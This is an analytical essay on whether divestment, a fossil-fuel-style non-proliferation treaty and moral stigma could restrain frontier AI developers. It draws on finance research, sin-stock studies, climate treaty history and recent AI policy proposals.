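When a university sells ExxonMobil shares, another investor pays the university, and the company neither gains nor loses money. The sale affects the company only if it lowers the share price. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year and will buy it for $100, a return of 10%. If there are fewer buyers and the price falls to $95, the same $10 is a return of about 10.5%. The company now has to offer 10.5% to anyone who buys its new shares, so it would lose by issuing them to fund a project that earns 10.2%.

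How far the price falls depends on how much persuading the remaining investors need. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, built a model to estimate this. They compare a market in which all investors care only about risk and return with one in which some of them refuse to hold the targeted companies. The refusal raises the return that targeted companies must offer, relative to other companies, by approximately:

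P × V × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

In a 2023 presentation, Berk and van Binsbergen gave each quantity a value from American data:

- **P** is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset. They used 6 percentage points.
- **V** is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's value. They used 27%, the share of a broad American index made up of companies that a related ethical index, FTSE4Good, leaves out.
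- **s** is the share of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse the targeted companies. They used 2%, the proportion of mutual fund money in ESG funds.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the returns on targeted shares and other shares, where 1 means that they move in perfect step. They measured 0.93.

The calculation is 6 × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²), which comes to about 0.0045 percentage points. A company that issued $1 billion of new shares would have to offer buyers about $45,000 more a year.

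The term s/(1 − s) represents the extra shares that the remaining investors must hold. If half of all investors refuse, the other half must hold twice as many targeted shares as before. The term 1 − ρ² represents the extra risk of holding them. Investors who buy more oil shares can sell other shares that move in nearly the same way, so they need only a small discount. The table varies only the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse.

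| Share of wealth that refuses | Rise in required return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0045 |
| 10% | 0.024 |
| 33% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.88 |

The highest estimate of ESG investors' share, about 33%, comes from their own industry groups. In the earlier example, a rise of 0.11 percentage points in the required return would lower the stock price from $100 to about $98.90. Berk says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that at least 86% of investors would have to refuse to invest before the required return rose by a full percentage point.

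Berk and van Binsbergen also found that companies' share prices rose by about 0.24% when they joined FTSE4Good, which is too small a rise to distinguish from chance. The data therefore match the model, in which divestment alone costs large companies very little. But the model leaves out any effect that divestment might have on investors' expectations about future laws.

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares in objectionable companies and voting to change them. Investors who divest pass their votes to people who probably care less about the issue. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, van Binsbergen points out that investors with 49% of the votes need only a little more to win. In June 2021 a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of much larger investors.

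### Evidence from shunned companies

Their reputation seems to have raised the cost of capital for tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies by much more than the model predicts. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared these "sin stocks" with shares in similar American companies from 1965 to 2006. The sin stocks returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points more a month, or more than 3 percentage points a year, and investors valued them 15% to 20% lower after allowing for other differences. Institutions held about 23% of their shares, compared with 28% at similar companies. Pension funds and universities avoided them, but mutual funds did not. The companies also borrowed more, as one would expect if issuing shares was expensive.

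The extra return is hundreds of times larger than the 0.0045 points in Berk and van Binsbergen's example, so investors' refusal to hold the shares probably doesn't explain it alone. Hong and Kacperczyk attribute part of it to the risk of lawsuits. Tobacco investors may also have been lucky, since the companies did better in court than many people had expected. But sin stocks other than tobacco also returned about 2.5% a year more than similar shares. Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) repeated the test with later data in *Shunned Stocks and Market States* and found that the pattern had not faded the way such patterns usually do.

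Shivaram Rajgopal, Robert Eccles and Jing Xie reached a different conclusion about the two decades from 2000, according to Columbia Business School. They counted weapons and fossil fuel companies as sin stocks as well. Institutions held fewer of these shares too, but the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for the companies' size, age, profits, research spending and other features. They also found no sign that investors valued the companies lower or charged them more for new equity, but the companies did pay more for new loans and bonds, especially in tobacco, gambling and fossil fuels.

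Rajgopal attributes this to debt markets being smaller than stock markets, which makes each lender who refuses harder to replace. Ansar and colleagues had similarly expected fossil fuel divestment to hurt coal companies more than oil companies, because coal shares have fewer buyers, and to make large, difficult projects harder to finance.

The disagreement about shares is partly about whether researchers should control for profits. A company's shares may be cheap because its profits are low, and researchers who ignore profits would wrongly attribute the low price to stigma. But stigma may itself cause the low profits by driving away customers and staff, and researchers who control for profits would then miss some of the damage. The finding about debt is more useful to campaigners because it held even after controlling for profits.

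In *Economics and Climate Justice Activism*, Pollin examined how much money investors had withdrawn and how share prices responded to divestment events. Pollin found that the campaigns had not done significant economic damage to fossil fuel companies as a whole, although they had mobilized public opinion against the industry.

### What divestment announcements lead investors to expect

Even if divestment does little financial damage, news of it might change what other investors expect. Researchers test this with event studies, which compare a company's share price around the time of an announcement with the price expected from its usual relation to the market. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* applies this method to 51 fossil fuel companies listed in the United States. Their share prices fell around the announcements, even after allowing for changes in the oil price,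 but the companies barely changed how they did business.

El Ouadghiri, Gomes and colleagues, in *Investor Attention to the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement and Stock Returns*, found that fossil fuel shares did better in weeks when Americans searched for and read more about divestment. They suggest that the publicity drew bargain hunters to shares that were already cheap. A divestment announcement could still lower a company's share price for a few days until the lower price attracts buyers, in which case its cost of capital would hardly change.

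Becht and colleagues make the strongest case that divestment announcements matter, using Ireland as an example. In 2016 the Catholic aid agency Trócaire began urging the country's state investment fund to sell its fossil fuel shares. Parliament voted in favour of a divestment bill on 26 January 2017 and adopted it on 12 July 2018. The news drew more than 21,000 posts and reposts on Twitter in two days. The fund had only €72 million in 38 fossil fuel companies, including 21,350 of ExxonMobil's roughly 4.26 billion shares.

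Yet in the week around each date, shares in the 40 American companies with the largest reserves fell relative to what would be expected from the world stock market's movements. They fell by 3.4% ($31 billion) the first time and 4.1% ($21 billion) the second. The Irish fund owned shares in only 16 of the 40. On the day the 2018 news spread most widely, shares in heavy emitters in other industries, such as cement, also fell, although the fund had no plan to sell them. Becht and colleagues conclude that investors had grown more worried about future climate policy. In 2021 Ireland passed a climate law that included a commitment to stop issuing new licences for oil and gas exploration.

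A vote in one small country seems unlikely to have cost American companies $21 billion. Becht and colleagues compared the shares with the world stock market, not the oil price, so a fall in oil prices that week would look like an effect of the vote. Growing public concern about the climate could also have caused both the sale and the later law. The cement companies are still useful evidence that divestment does not work only through the sale of shares.

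Ansar and colleagues think stigma threatens fossil fuel companies far more than the sale of their shares does, because it can lead neutral investors to expect lower profits. If investors came to see a one in four chance of a law that would halve a company's future profits, its expected profits, and roughly its share price, would fall by 12.5%. In the earlier example, the price would fall by only about 1% even if a third of investors refused the shares. Analysts in the 1990s likewise blamed Philip Morris's low share price mainly on fear of lawsuits.

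According to Grist, Ben Caldecott, who worked on the study with Ansar, said that in every case they reviewed, divestment campaigners had successfully lobbied for restrictive laws. This doesn't show that divestment caused the laws. Congress passed its main sanctions against South Africa in 1986, and Harvard and Columbia were still selling their shares in 1986 and 1987. States were suing tobacco companies in the same years that their pension funds began to sell. In both cases, divestment was one part of a much larger campaign.

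### AI in investors' portfolios

Investors who avoided AI companies would give up far more of the market than those who avoid fossil fuel companies. *如何回避AI？* ("How to avoid AI?") (赵) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that chip makers, cloud providers and other AI infrastructure companies make up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) cites an estimate that American state and local pension funds have at least $578 billion, or 9% of their assets, in AI-related companies. Avoiding those companies would also have been expensive, since an index of AI-related shares beat the market by about 11 percentage points a year over roughly the two years to September 2026.

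In Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, investors' refusal to hold an industry's shares raises its required return more when the industry is larger. If AI makes up 40% of the market and a third of investors refuse, the required return rises by 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.11. If AI shares also moved less closely with the rest of the market, with a correlation of 0.8, the rise would be 0.43 points. The remaining investors would have to put more of their money into one industry, and many of them already think they have too much in it. But it is much harder to persuade a third of investors to give up 40% of the market than to give up oil.

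The investors most used to refusing shares on moral grounds have been buying shares in AI companies. Ellmen writes that sustainable funds have built up large technology holdings since the early 2000s, because these companies gave good returns and seemed to do little harm to the climate. FTSE4Good includes Microsoft and Amazon, so both count as clean in Berk and van Binsbergen's model. In 2024 the Ford Foundation and two other American philanthropic investors bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million, because they thought the company's mission fitted their own. The share price has since risen about fiftyfold. Stand.earth also lists the Ford Foundation as a notable fossil fuel divester, so it is the kind of institution that an AI campaign would most want to recruit. To join, the foundation would have to condemn a company that it chose partly for ethical reasons and that has made it a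 great deal of money.

Some pension funds are reducing their exposure to AI, but for financial reasons. The Australian Retirement Trust, Canada's La Caisse and Britain's People's Pension all hold a smaller proportion of American shares than the global index does. *全球超级养老金集体减配美股，AI集中度敲响警钟！* (金融界, 2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* survey, reports that the funds worry that a few large technology companies dominate the market, but are not generally rejecting AI's prospects. Monte Tarbox, who manages New York City's public pension investments, recently turned down a private equity fund because too much of it was in AI.

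Sales like these can be much larger than sales made for moral reasons without stigmatizing anyone. CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, cut its holding of the chip maker Nvidia from about 76 million shares at the end of 2025 to 46 million in June 2026. The roughly 30 million shares it shed would have been worth about $3.8 billion even at Nvidia's lowest closing price that autumn, many times the value of Ireland's entire fossil fuel portfolio. The Irish sale became a public condemnation because campaigners had spent two years explaining why it was wrong to own the shares. A fund that sells AI shares to spread its risk gives the public no reason to think worse of AI companies, and it may buy the shares back when they are cheaper.

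Pension funds' exposure to AI shares could also turn people against an AI campaign. Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, during which time its chief executive resigned. Anthony Randazzo, whose institute estimated pension funds' AI holdings, told John that taxpayers and public services such as schools are the first to pay when such losses continue. Campaigners who drove down AI shares would hurt teachers and police officers whose support they need. They might also provoke laws against divestment, as fossil fuel campaigners did in some American states.

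Shareholders who stay invested can vote, but so far some are using their votes to ask about finances. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals it has filed at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each to disclose how much revenue its AI products earn and how much they would need to earn to justify their cost. The group mentions possibly existential risks to society, but these proposals would make just as much sense if AI were harmless. Ordinary shareholders' votes also have less influence at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold shares with extra votes. A shareholder who wants a company to stop pursuing superintelligence is also asking other shareholders to give up the profits that many of them invested for.

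### AI developers' need for outside money

OpenAI and Anthropic may be more vulnerable to investors' disapproval than tobacco and oil companies were. A profitable cigarette maker can pay for its factories out of its earnings, so a low share price does it little immediate harm. OpenAI and Anthropic still need outside money to pay for computing. Both have been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Ellmen reported in October that Anthropic's offering would probably value the company at $1.5 trillion.

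Even so, a modest fall in share price would not stop AI companies from raising money. For example, at a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $60 billion by selling 4% of the company. If stigma reduced that value by a tenth, it would have to sell about 4.4% to raise the same amount. Its existing owners would be slightly poorer, but the company could buy just as many chips. Campaigners could slow its research only if the price fell much further or investors refused to buy at any price. That seems unlikely while AI companies attract 87% of all venture capital.

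Fear of regulation is more likely to lower an AI developer's value than investors' refusal to hold its shares on moral grounds. Much of that value comes from profits that investors expect many years from now, perhaps from models far more capable than today's. If investors found it credible that governments would prohibit those models, the developer's value could fall much more than it would from losing a few university endowments. Divestment would then help mainly by making prohibition seem more likely, as Becht and colleagues think it did for carbon emissions.

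Debt is the other possible weak point, since Rajgopal found that stigmatized companies pay more to borrow. AI-related borrowers have issued nearly half of this year's new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind that pension funds and insurers prefer. If enough of these investors refused to buy them, borrowers might struggle to raise such large sums elsewhere. But the biggest borrowers are cloud companies with other profitable businesses. Alphabet, for example, has about $130 billion of debt and a stock market value of about $4 trillion, so it could pay a higher interest rate or fund more of its AI research from advertising. Raising the cost of capital for the whole industry would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, and could leave Google with a larger lead.

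## The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for limiting AI

Thirty countries are now developing a treaty to end the production of coal, oil and gas. Governments can close oil wells, which selling oil shares doesn't do. The treaty is a supply-side policy, meaning it would limit production of a harmful thing instead of demand for it. Some opponents of superintelligence want a similar treaty to stop companies from training much more powerful AI models.

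### Why some climate scholars turned to supply

Most climate policies, such as carbon taxes and efficiency standards, try to get people to burn less fuel. The Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, doesn't mention coal, oil or gas. In *Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty*, Newell and Simms (2019) pointed out that fossil fuels still supplied 81% of the world's energy and that demand for all three was growing. They wanted governments to limit production as well, as many had already done with asbestos and leaded petrol.

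Part of the case for limiting production is economic. When one country uses less oil, the price falls and other countries can afford more of it. Limiting production pushes the price up, so it works better alongside policies that reduce demand than either does alone. Limits also work best before companies build anything. Once a company has paid for a mine, it will keep digging as long as coal sells for more than it costs to extract, even if it never recovers the cost of the mine. The main objection is that if Canada pumps less oil, producers elsewhere may pump more. The Ecofiscal Commission's *Arguments for and against “supply-side” climate policies* calls this leakage a big challenge.

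Supporters also say that production is easier to check than emissions. To tax emissions, officials have to measure invisible gas from hundreds or thousands of power stations and factories, whose owners know far more about them than inspectors do. Mines and wells are fewer and larger. Newell and Simms note that they are visible in satellite images, and that companies already measure their output for tax purposes. Other governments and campaign groups could therefore catch a country that broke its promise, and countries that can check on each other may be willing to promise more.

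The moral case for banning production may also be easier to make than the case for limiting emissions. A coal mine has an owner, a location and neighbours who breathe its dust, whereas few people can picture a tonne of carbon dioxide, and most of the benefit of avoiding it goes to strangers in the future. Newell and Simms quote the economists Paul Collier and Anthony Venables, who suggest that closing the world's coal mines in an agreed order could create "the moral force needed to mobilize collective international action".

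Some of this moral advantage comes from hiding the cost. Drivers notice a fuel tax because they pay it at the pump. A ban on new wells seems to fall on oil companies, but it would also raise petrol prices, and opponents would be quick to tell drivers so.

### The proposed treaty

Newell and Simms modelled their proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and countries that agreed to go without the weapons could get help with civilian nuclear power. The fossil fuel version also has three parts: no new production, a fair phase-out of existing production, and support for countries that would struggle to do without it.

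To stop new production, governments would need a public register of the world's fossil fuel reserves and an agency to maintain it. They would then agree on how much of each fuel has to stay in the ground.

The phase-out would begin with rich countries that have long burned a lot of their own fuel. Newell and Simms suggest starting with coal, because only nine countries have large coal industries. The United States, Australia and Germany would close their mines first, followed by Russia and Poland, then China and South Africa, and finally Indonesia and India. The first group would act only if the others agreed not to mine more coal in the meantime.

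A global fund would support poorer countries with money redirected from fossil fuel subsidies and perhaps raised through a worldwide carbon tax. It would pay for clean energy, not for leaving oil in the ground. Newell and Simms are wary of compensating countries for lost revenue because others may see requests for such payments as extortion. Ecuador once asked for $3.6 billion not to drill under the Yasuní national park, but had collected only about $13 million when it gave up in 2013.

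Newell and Simms admit that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. The nuclear powers had a selfish reason to support the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Most countries already have some fossil fuels, so a fossil fuel treaty would require them to give up something they have. The nuclear powers have also been slow to disarm, and any country can easily withdraw from the 1968 treaty. Newell and Simms use that treaty mainly as a precedent for rivals agreeing quickly, since they negotiated it in about three years at the height of the Cold War.

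### From Pacific islands to Santa Marta

Pacific island states, which rising seas threaten most, were among the first to ask for limits on production. In the Suva Declaration of 2015, their leaders called for a halt to new coal mines. Vancouver endorsed the proposed treaty in 2020, and the campaign group behind it, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, now lists 199 cities and other local governments as supporters, including Kolkata and many Kenyan counties. The group compares them to the nuclear-free cities of the Cold War. In 2022 Vanuatu became the first country to call for the treaty at the United Nations, and the European Parliament urged EU governments to work on such a treaty.

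Antigua and Barbuda and Timor-Leste became the treaty's first supporters outside the Pacific in 2023, according to Common Dreams' *Two More Countries Join Growing Bloc of Nations*. Down To Earth's *COP30* reports that Cambodia was the 18th country to join, in November 2025. A year later, 30 countries had joined. Anadolu Ajansı's *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı* lists St Vincent and the Grenadines, Guatemala, Panama, Nepal, Kenya and Ghana among the latest. Panama's environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, said an "oil mafia" was holding everyone hostage and that the hostages had fallen in love with their kidnappers.

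A few members produce some oil or gas, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the other largest producers have not joined. The members have not begun formal negotiations.

Their best chance to begin may come from a separate series of conferences. At the 2025 UN climate talks in Brazil, a group of states blocked any mention of phasing out fossil fuels. Colombia and the Netherlands responded by inviting willing governments to a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, on 28 and 29 April 2026. The organizers did not invite the United States (Crescente's *Una conferenza sul clima senza gli ostruzionisti* (2026)). Representatives of 57 countries came, and the organizers chose not to press them for binding agreements or deadlines (PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026)). The German foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung concluded in *Konferenz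 von Santa Marta plant Ausstieg aus fossilen Brennstoffen* (2026) that the meeting produced more tasks than final results.

Colombia, one of the hosts, soon left the coalition under a new president. Gustavo Petro had stopped awarding new contracts for oil and gas exploration, but his successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August promising to revive exploration. The new environment minister blamed Petro's restrictions for gas shortages that had pushed some factories to dirtier fuels. Ireland and Tuvalu will host the next conference in July 2027, where treaty supporters hope to win a mandate to negotiate, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31*.

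By November, 23 countries had announced national or regional plans to move away from fossil fuels, or had said they would write them (AsiaOne, *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia*, 2026). The treaty campaigners examined the European plans and found almost no new policies in them.

### A treaty begun by states without the industry

The 30 countries produce so little coal, oil and gas that stopping would do little to slow climate change. They plan to make production shameful first and recruit the producers later. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative argues that a group of first movers can change politics and social norms, as it says happened with nuclear weapons, landmines and ozone-destroying chemicals.

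The 1997 landmine ban is a better example than the 1987 ozone agreement, because the United States, a leading producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, pushed for the ozone agreement from the start. Canada and campaign groups led the effort to ban landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Most countries that once made the mines have stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades although it never joined the treaty. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion. No nuclear power has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which countries without them adopted in 2017.

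These cases suggest that outsiders can stigmatize something that powerful governments don't need much. Governments need oil far more than landmines, and they may come to see advanced AI as similarly necessary.

Norms about fossil fuels show some signs of shifting anyway. At the November 2026 climate talks in Turkey, ministers and envoys from 23 countries asked to restore the phrase "transitioning away from fossil fuels" to the main text, according to Carbon Brief's *23 countries call for COP31 cover text* (2026). The countries included producers such as Brazil, Indonesia and the United Kingdom. The phrase stayed out, and the talks ended without agreement, partly because of that dispute (Callari, *The Six Biggest Takeaways From COP31*, 2026).

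The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* accuses rich countries of using the phrase as a smokescreen while they expand extraction and refuse to pay for poorer countries' transitions. The campaigners may be right about the motives, but governments don't usually fake support for an idea that nobody respects. It is harder to credit the treaty campaign with the change, because nearly 200 countries had already agreed to "transition away" from fossil fuels in 2023, when only about a dozen supported the treaty.

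### Proposals for AI

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is a single sentence and leaves open who would enforce the prohibition.

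Draft treaties fill in some of that detail. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published one whose main rule is a worldwide cap on the computing used to train a model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organization, published a stricter draft in November 2025. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and governments would forbid research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

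UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for something milder. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

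The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned people's trust because governments held their makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the same standard must apply" to AI. Like other safety regulation, this standard could improve AI companies' standing, but it would fall well short of the prohibition that the superintelligence statement demands.

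The three parts of the fossil fuel treaty correspond to these proposals unevenly:

| Part | Nuclear weapons | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new production | No new nuclear powers | No new mines or wells | No training above a set limit |
| Phase-out | Nuclear powers disarm | Rich producers close first | Chips move to monitored sites, but existing models stay in use |
| Support | Civilian nuclear power | Money for clean energy | Shared computing power |

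AI campaigners ask for little phasing out of existing models because most of them think the danger lies in future ones. This makes their demand easier to accept in one respect, since an AI company could keep selling the models it has, whereas an oil company would have to close profitable wells. A cap might also protect the leading AI companies from new competitors, much as a ban on new mines helps the owners of old ones. But investors have put in money expecting much better models, so the companies would probably still fight a cap. If they didn't, critics would suspect regulatory capture.

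### What plays the part of the oil well

A training run is the closest equivalent to extracting oil because it produces a new model. During the run, computers adjust the model using enormous amounts of data. The data centre is like the oil field, and the chips are like the drilling equipment.

A satellite can find a large data centre about as easily as it can find an oil field, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building, and probably to records of what the chips had done. Newell and Simms mention a useful precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one country demand a surprise inspection of another. Governments may find it harder to accept such inspections in data centres that also hold military or commercial secrets.

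AI campaigners also lose some of the moral advantage of a supply-side ban. People object to coal mines, and inspectors can count them. Many people can understand an objection to superintelligence, but inspectors cannot tell in advance whether a training run will produce it. They can check a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, but that limit is at least as abstract as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a company that reaches 10²⁵ is unlikely to provoke disgust. Data centres are visible and unpopular, but most of their work has nothing to do with superintelligence.

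Campaigners could deal with this by using the moral argument to win support for a prohibition and leaving the exact limit to experts. Drink-driving laws work similarly. Voters condemn drunk drivers, though few could name the breath-alcohol limit that police enforce. But experts could defend a particular limit with accident statistics, because drunk drivers had already killed people at measurable rates. Nobody has comparable evidence about how much computing makes a model dangerous.

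A treaty could also hasten what it is meant to prevent. Economists warn that oil producers who expect a ban may pump faster while they can, which is known as the green paradox. AI companies that expected a cap next year would have a strong reason to start their largest training runs now. An oil company that pumped faster would at least use up some of its oil, whereas an AI company would have a powerful model it could run indefinitely. Negotiators would therefore need an immediate freeze while they worked out the details.

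### Who would be compensated

An AI treaty would most obviously hurt AI companies, their investors and their staff. Few voters would want to compensate investors who knowingly bet on a technology that its own makers call dangerous, and most AI researchers could find other well-paid work. Oil workers in a town with no other employer have a much stronger claim to compensation.

Poorer countries have a better claim than investors, because they would be giving up the chance to develop frontier AI before they had gained much from it. The nuclear treaty offered countries in that position help with civilian technology. Delegates at the Barbados summit proposed something similar when they asked governments, companies and philanthropists to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The delegates wanted to help poorer countries build and use AI and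 did not ask them to accept limits in return, but negotiators could add that condition. The chips would have to be in monitored data centres, or the support would help countries evade the cap.

Existing users would miss out only on future improvements. That is a real loss if a better model would have led to new medicines, and a bigger loss than closing a coal mine where wind and solar power are already cheap.

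### Deposits, algorithms and chips

Closing an oil well is a more reliable form of disarmament than deleting a trained AI model, because other copies of the model may remain. An oil deposit stays where it is, and burning the oil uses it up. A model is a file that a thief can copy, and once a company has published it for anyone to download, governments cannot recall it by treaty.

Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for four years, the amount needed would fall by a factor of 64. A training run of 10²⁴ calculations, which the stricter draft would allow, would then produce a model as good as one that takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today, about three times what GPT-4 took. Governments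 would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually even small clusters of chips would be able to exceed it.

Oil has a milder version of this problem, since fracking let companies reach oil and gas they once had to leave in the ground. But drillers still need land and heavy machinery, whereas a better algorithm may be short enough to email. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. This would slow algorithmic progress, especially since researchers need a lot of computing to test their ideas, but it gives up much of the appeal of supply-side policy. Satellites can't detect a new algorithm, and many people who would support closing a dangerous factory would object to banning a mathematical paper.

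A treaty that only some countries join would also achieve less for AI than for fossil fuels. If a third of oil producers closed their wells, the climate would probably benefit somewhat, even after other producers raised output to replace part of the lost supply. But if campaigners are right about superintelligence, a single developer outside the treaty could kill people in every country that had joined. A treaty among 30 countries with no frontier developers would give almost no direct protection.

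However, the same fear could give AI producers a reason to join that oil producers lack. The United States and China would both be safer if nobody built a machine that might kill their citizens, just as the nuclear powers were safer when fewer other countries had nuclear weapons. That would make an AI treaty more like the nuclear treaty than the fossil fuel one. This depends on both governments believing in the danger, because a government that expects to control superintelligence will want to have it.

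AI's supply chain is much more concentrated than oil's. Most countries have some fossil fuels, but only a few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. China is trying to replace both, so this advantage for limiting AI may not last.

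For now, the most useful first backers of an AI treaty would be the places that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. None of them leads in frontier AI, but together they could limit how many chips the leaders get. That would give them far more power over AI than Vanuatu has over oil. They would also risk much more by using it, since they would be restricting some of their most valuable exports and defying the United States, which several of them rely on for protection.

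## Broad usefulness and the need for substitutes

People find AI useful for so many things that campaigners may struggle to disgrace it as they disgraced tobacco. The argument runs as follows:

1. Stigma attaches to an industry only if its product does harm when people use it as intended.
2. Cigarettes do harm when people use them as intended, but most uses of AI help the user.
3. So AI companies will resist stigma.

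According to WHO's *Regulating nicotine and tobacco products*, tobacco products are the only legal products that kill up to half of their regular users when people consume them as the makers recommend. A cigarette company can't blame misuse, because a smoker who dies of lung cancer used the product as the company intended. By contrast, when a chatbot helps a fraudster write convincing emails, its developer can say that its rules forbid fraud, and can train the next version to refuse.

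### Useful products that people turned against

A product can help its users and still become unacceptable because of what it does to other people, as happened with leaded petrol. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which let car makers build more powerful ones. But the lead in exhaust fumes harmed everyone nearby, especially children, whose intelligence it reduced. The United States began limiting lead in petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

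Asbestos was useful because it was cheap and didn't burn. Most of its victims were workers who breathed in the fibres while mining it or fitting it in ships and buildings. Lawsuits drove Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, into bankruptcy in 1982, and more than 60 countries have banned the material.

Burning fossil fuels is both useful and harmful. The gas that heats a house, for example, also warms the planet. Campaigners have still damaged the companies' reputation, but the fuels' usefulness has limited the effect of that stigma. Most people still burn the fuels, and most governments still allow new production.

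Nuclear power is the closest precedent for superintelligence, because people object to both mainly for what might go wrong. A reactor in normal operation harms almost nobody. Even counting the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, coal kills hundreds of times as many people for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Yet Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Fear of rare accidents was enough to stigmatize the industry, which contradicts the first premise. But that fear grew much stronger after disasters that everyone could see, and it has weakened as governments worry about the climate and energy supplies. Belgium, for example, repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

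Alcohol shows that harm in normal use doesn't guarantee stigma either. Drinking contributes to about 2.6 million deaths a year, but most drinkers enjoy it without serious trouble and resent anyone who tells them to stop. The United States prohibited alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Campaigners had more success when they condemned only drunk driving. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a bereaved mother founded in 1980, helped make it shameful. American deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers fell by about 40% between 1982 and 2023, though safer cars and stricter laws also contributed.

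The first premise is therefore too strong. Campaigners can more easily disgrace an industry whose product does harm in normal use, but they can also succeed against one whose product is merely frightening. Because the victims of leaded petrol were mostly bystanders, the second premise has to cover everyone AI affects as well as its users.

### AI's benefits and everyday harms

More than a billion people use AI, and it reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Some of its benefits reach people who don't use it. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, 32 were solved in six months during a wave of AI results, according to djbinder's count in the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026). The previous record was four in a year.

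Even this progress has drawbacks. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

In education, the results of randomized trials vary widely. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. The strongest students gained most. For *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's lessons with and without an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students with the tutor seldom used it, and their gains were small and similar to those of students without it. Liu and colleagues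 found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026) that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

Companion chatbots are the AI product most like cigarettes, because any harm comes from using them as their makers intend. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But lonely people may be more likely to want an artificial friend, and about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

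Other harms fall on people who may never use a chatbot. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) lists several, including deepfakes, deadlier warfare, the exploitation of data workers in poorer countries, and the use of people's creative work without permission or payment. Some of these involve misuse, but intended uses can also cause harm, as when an employer replaces a translator with a chatbot. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Miller expected white-collar workers who lose their jobs to be effective opponents of AI because they are educated, politically engaged and would have time to organize.

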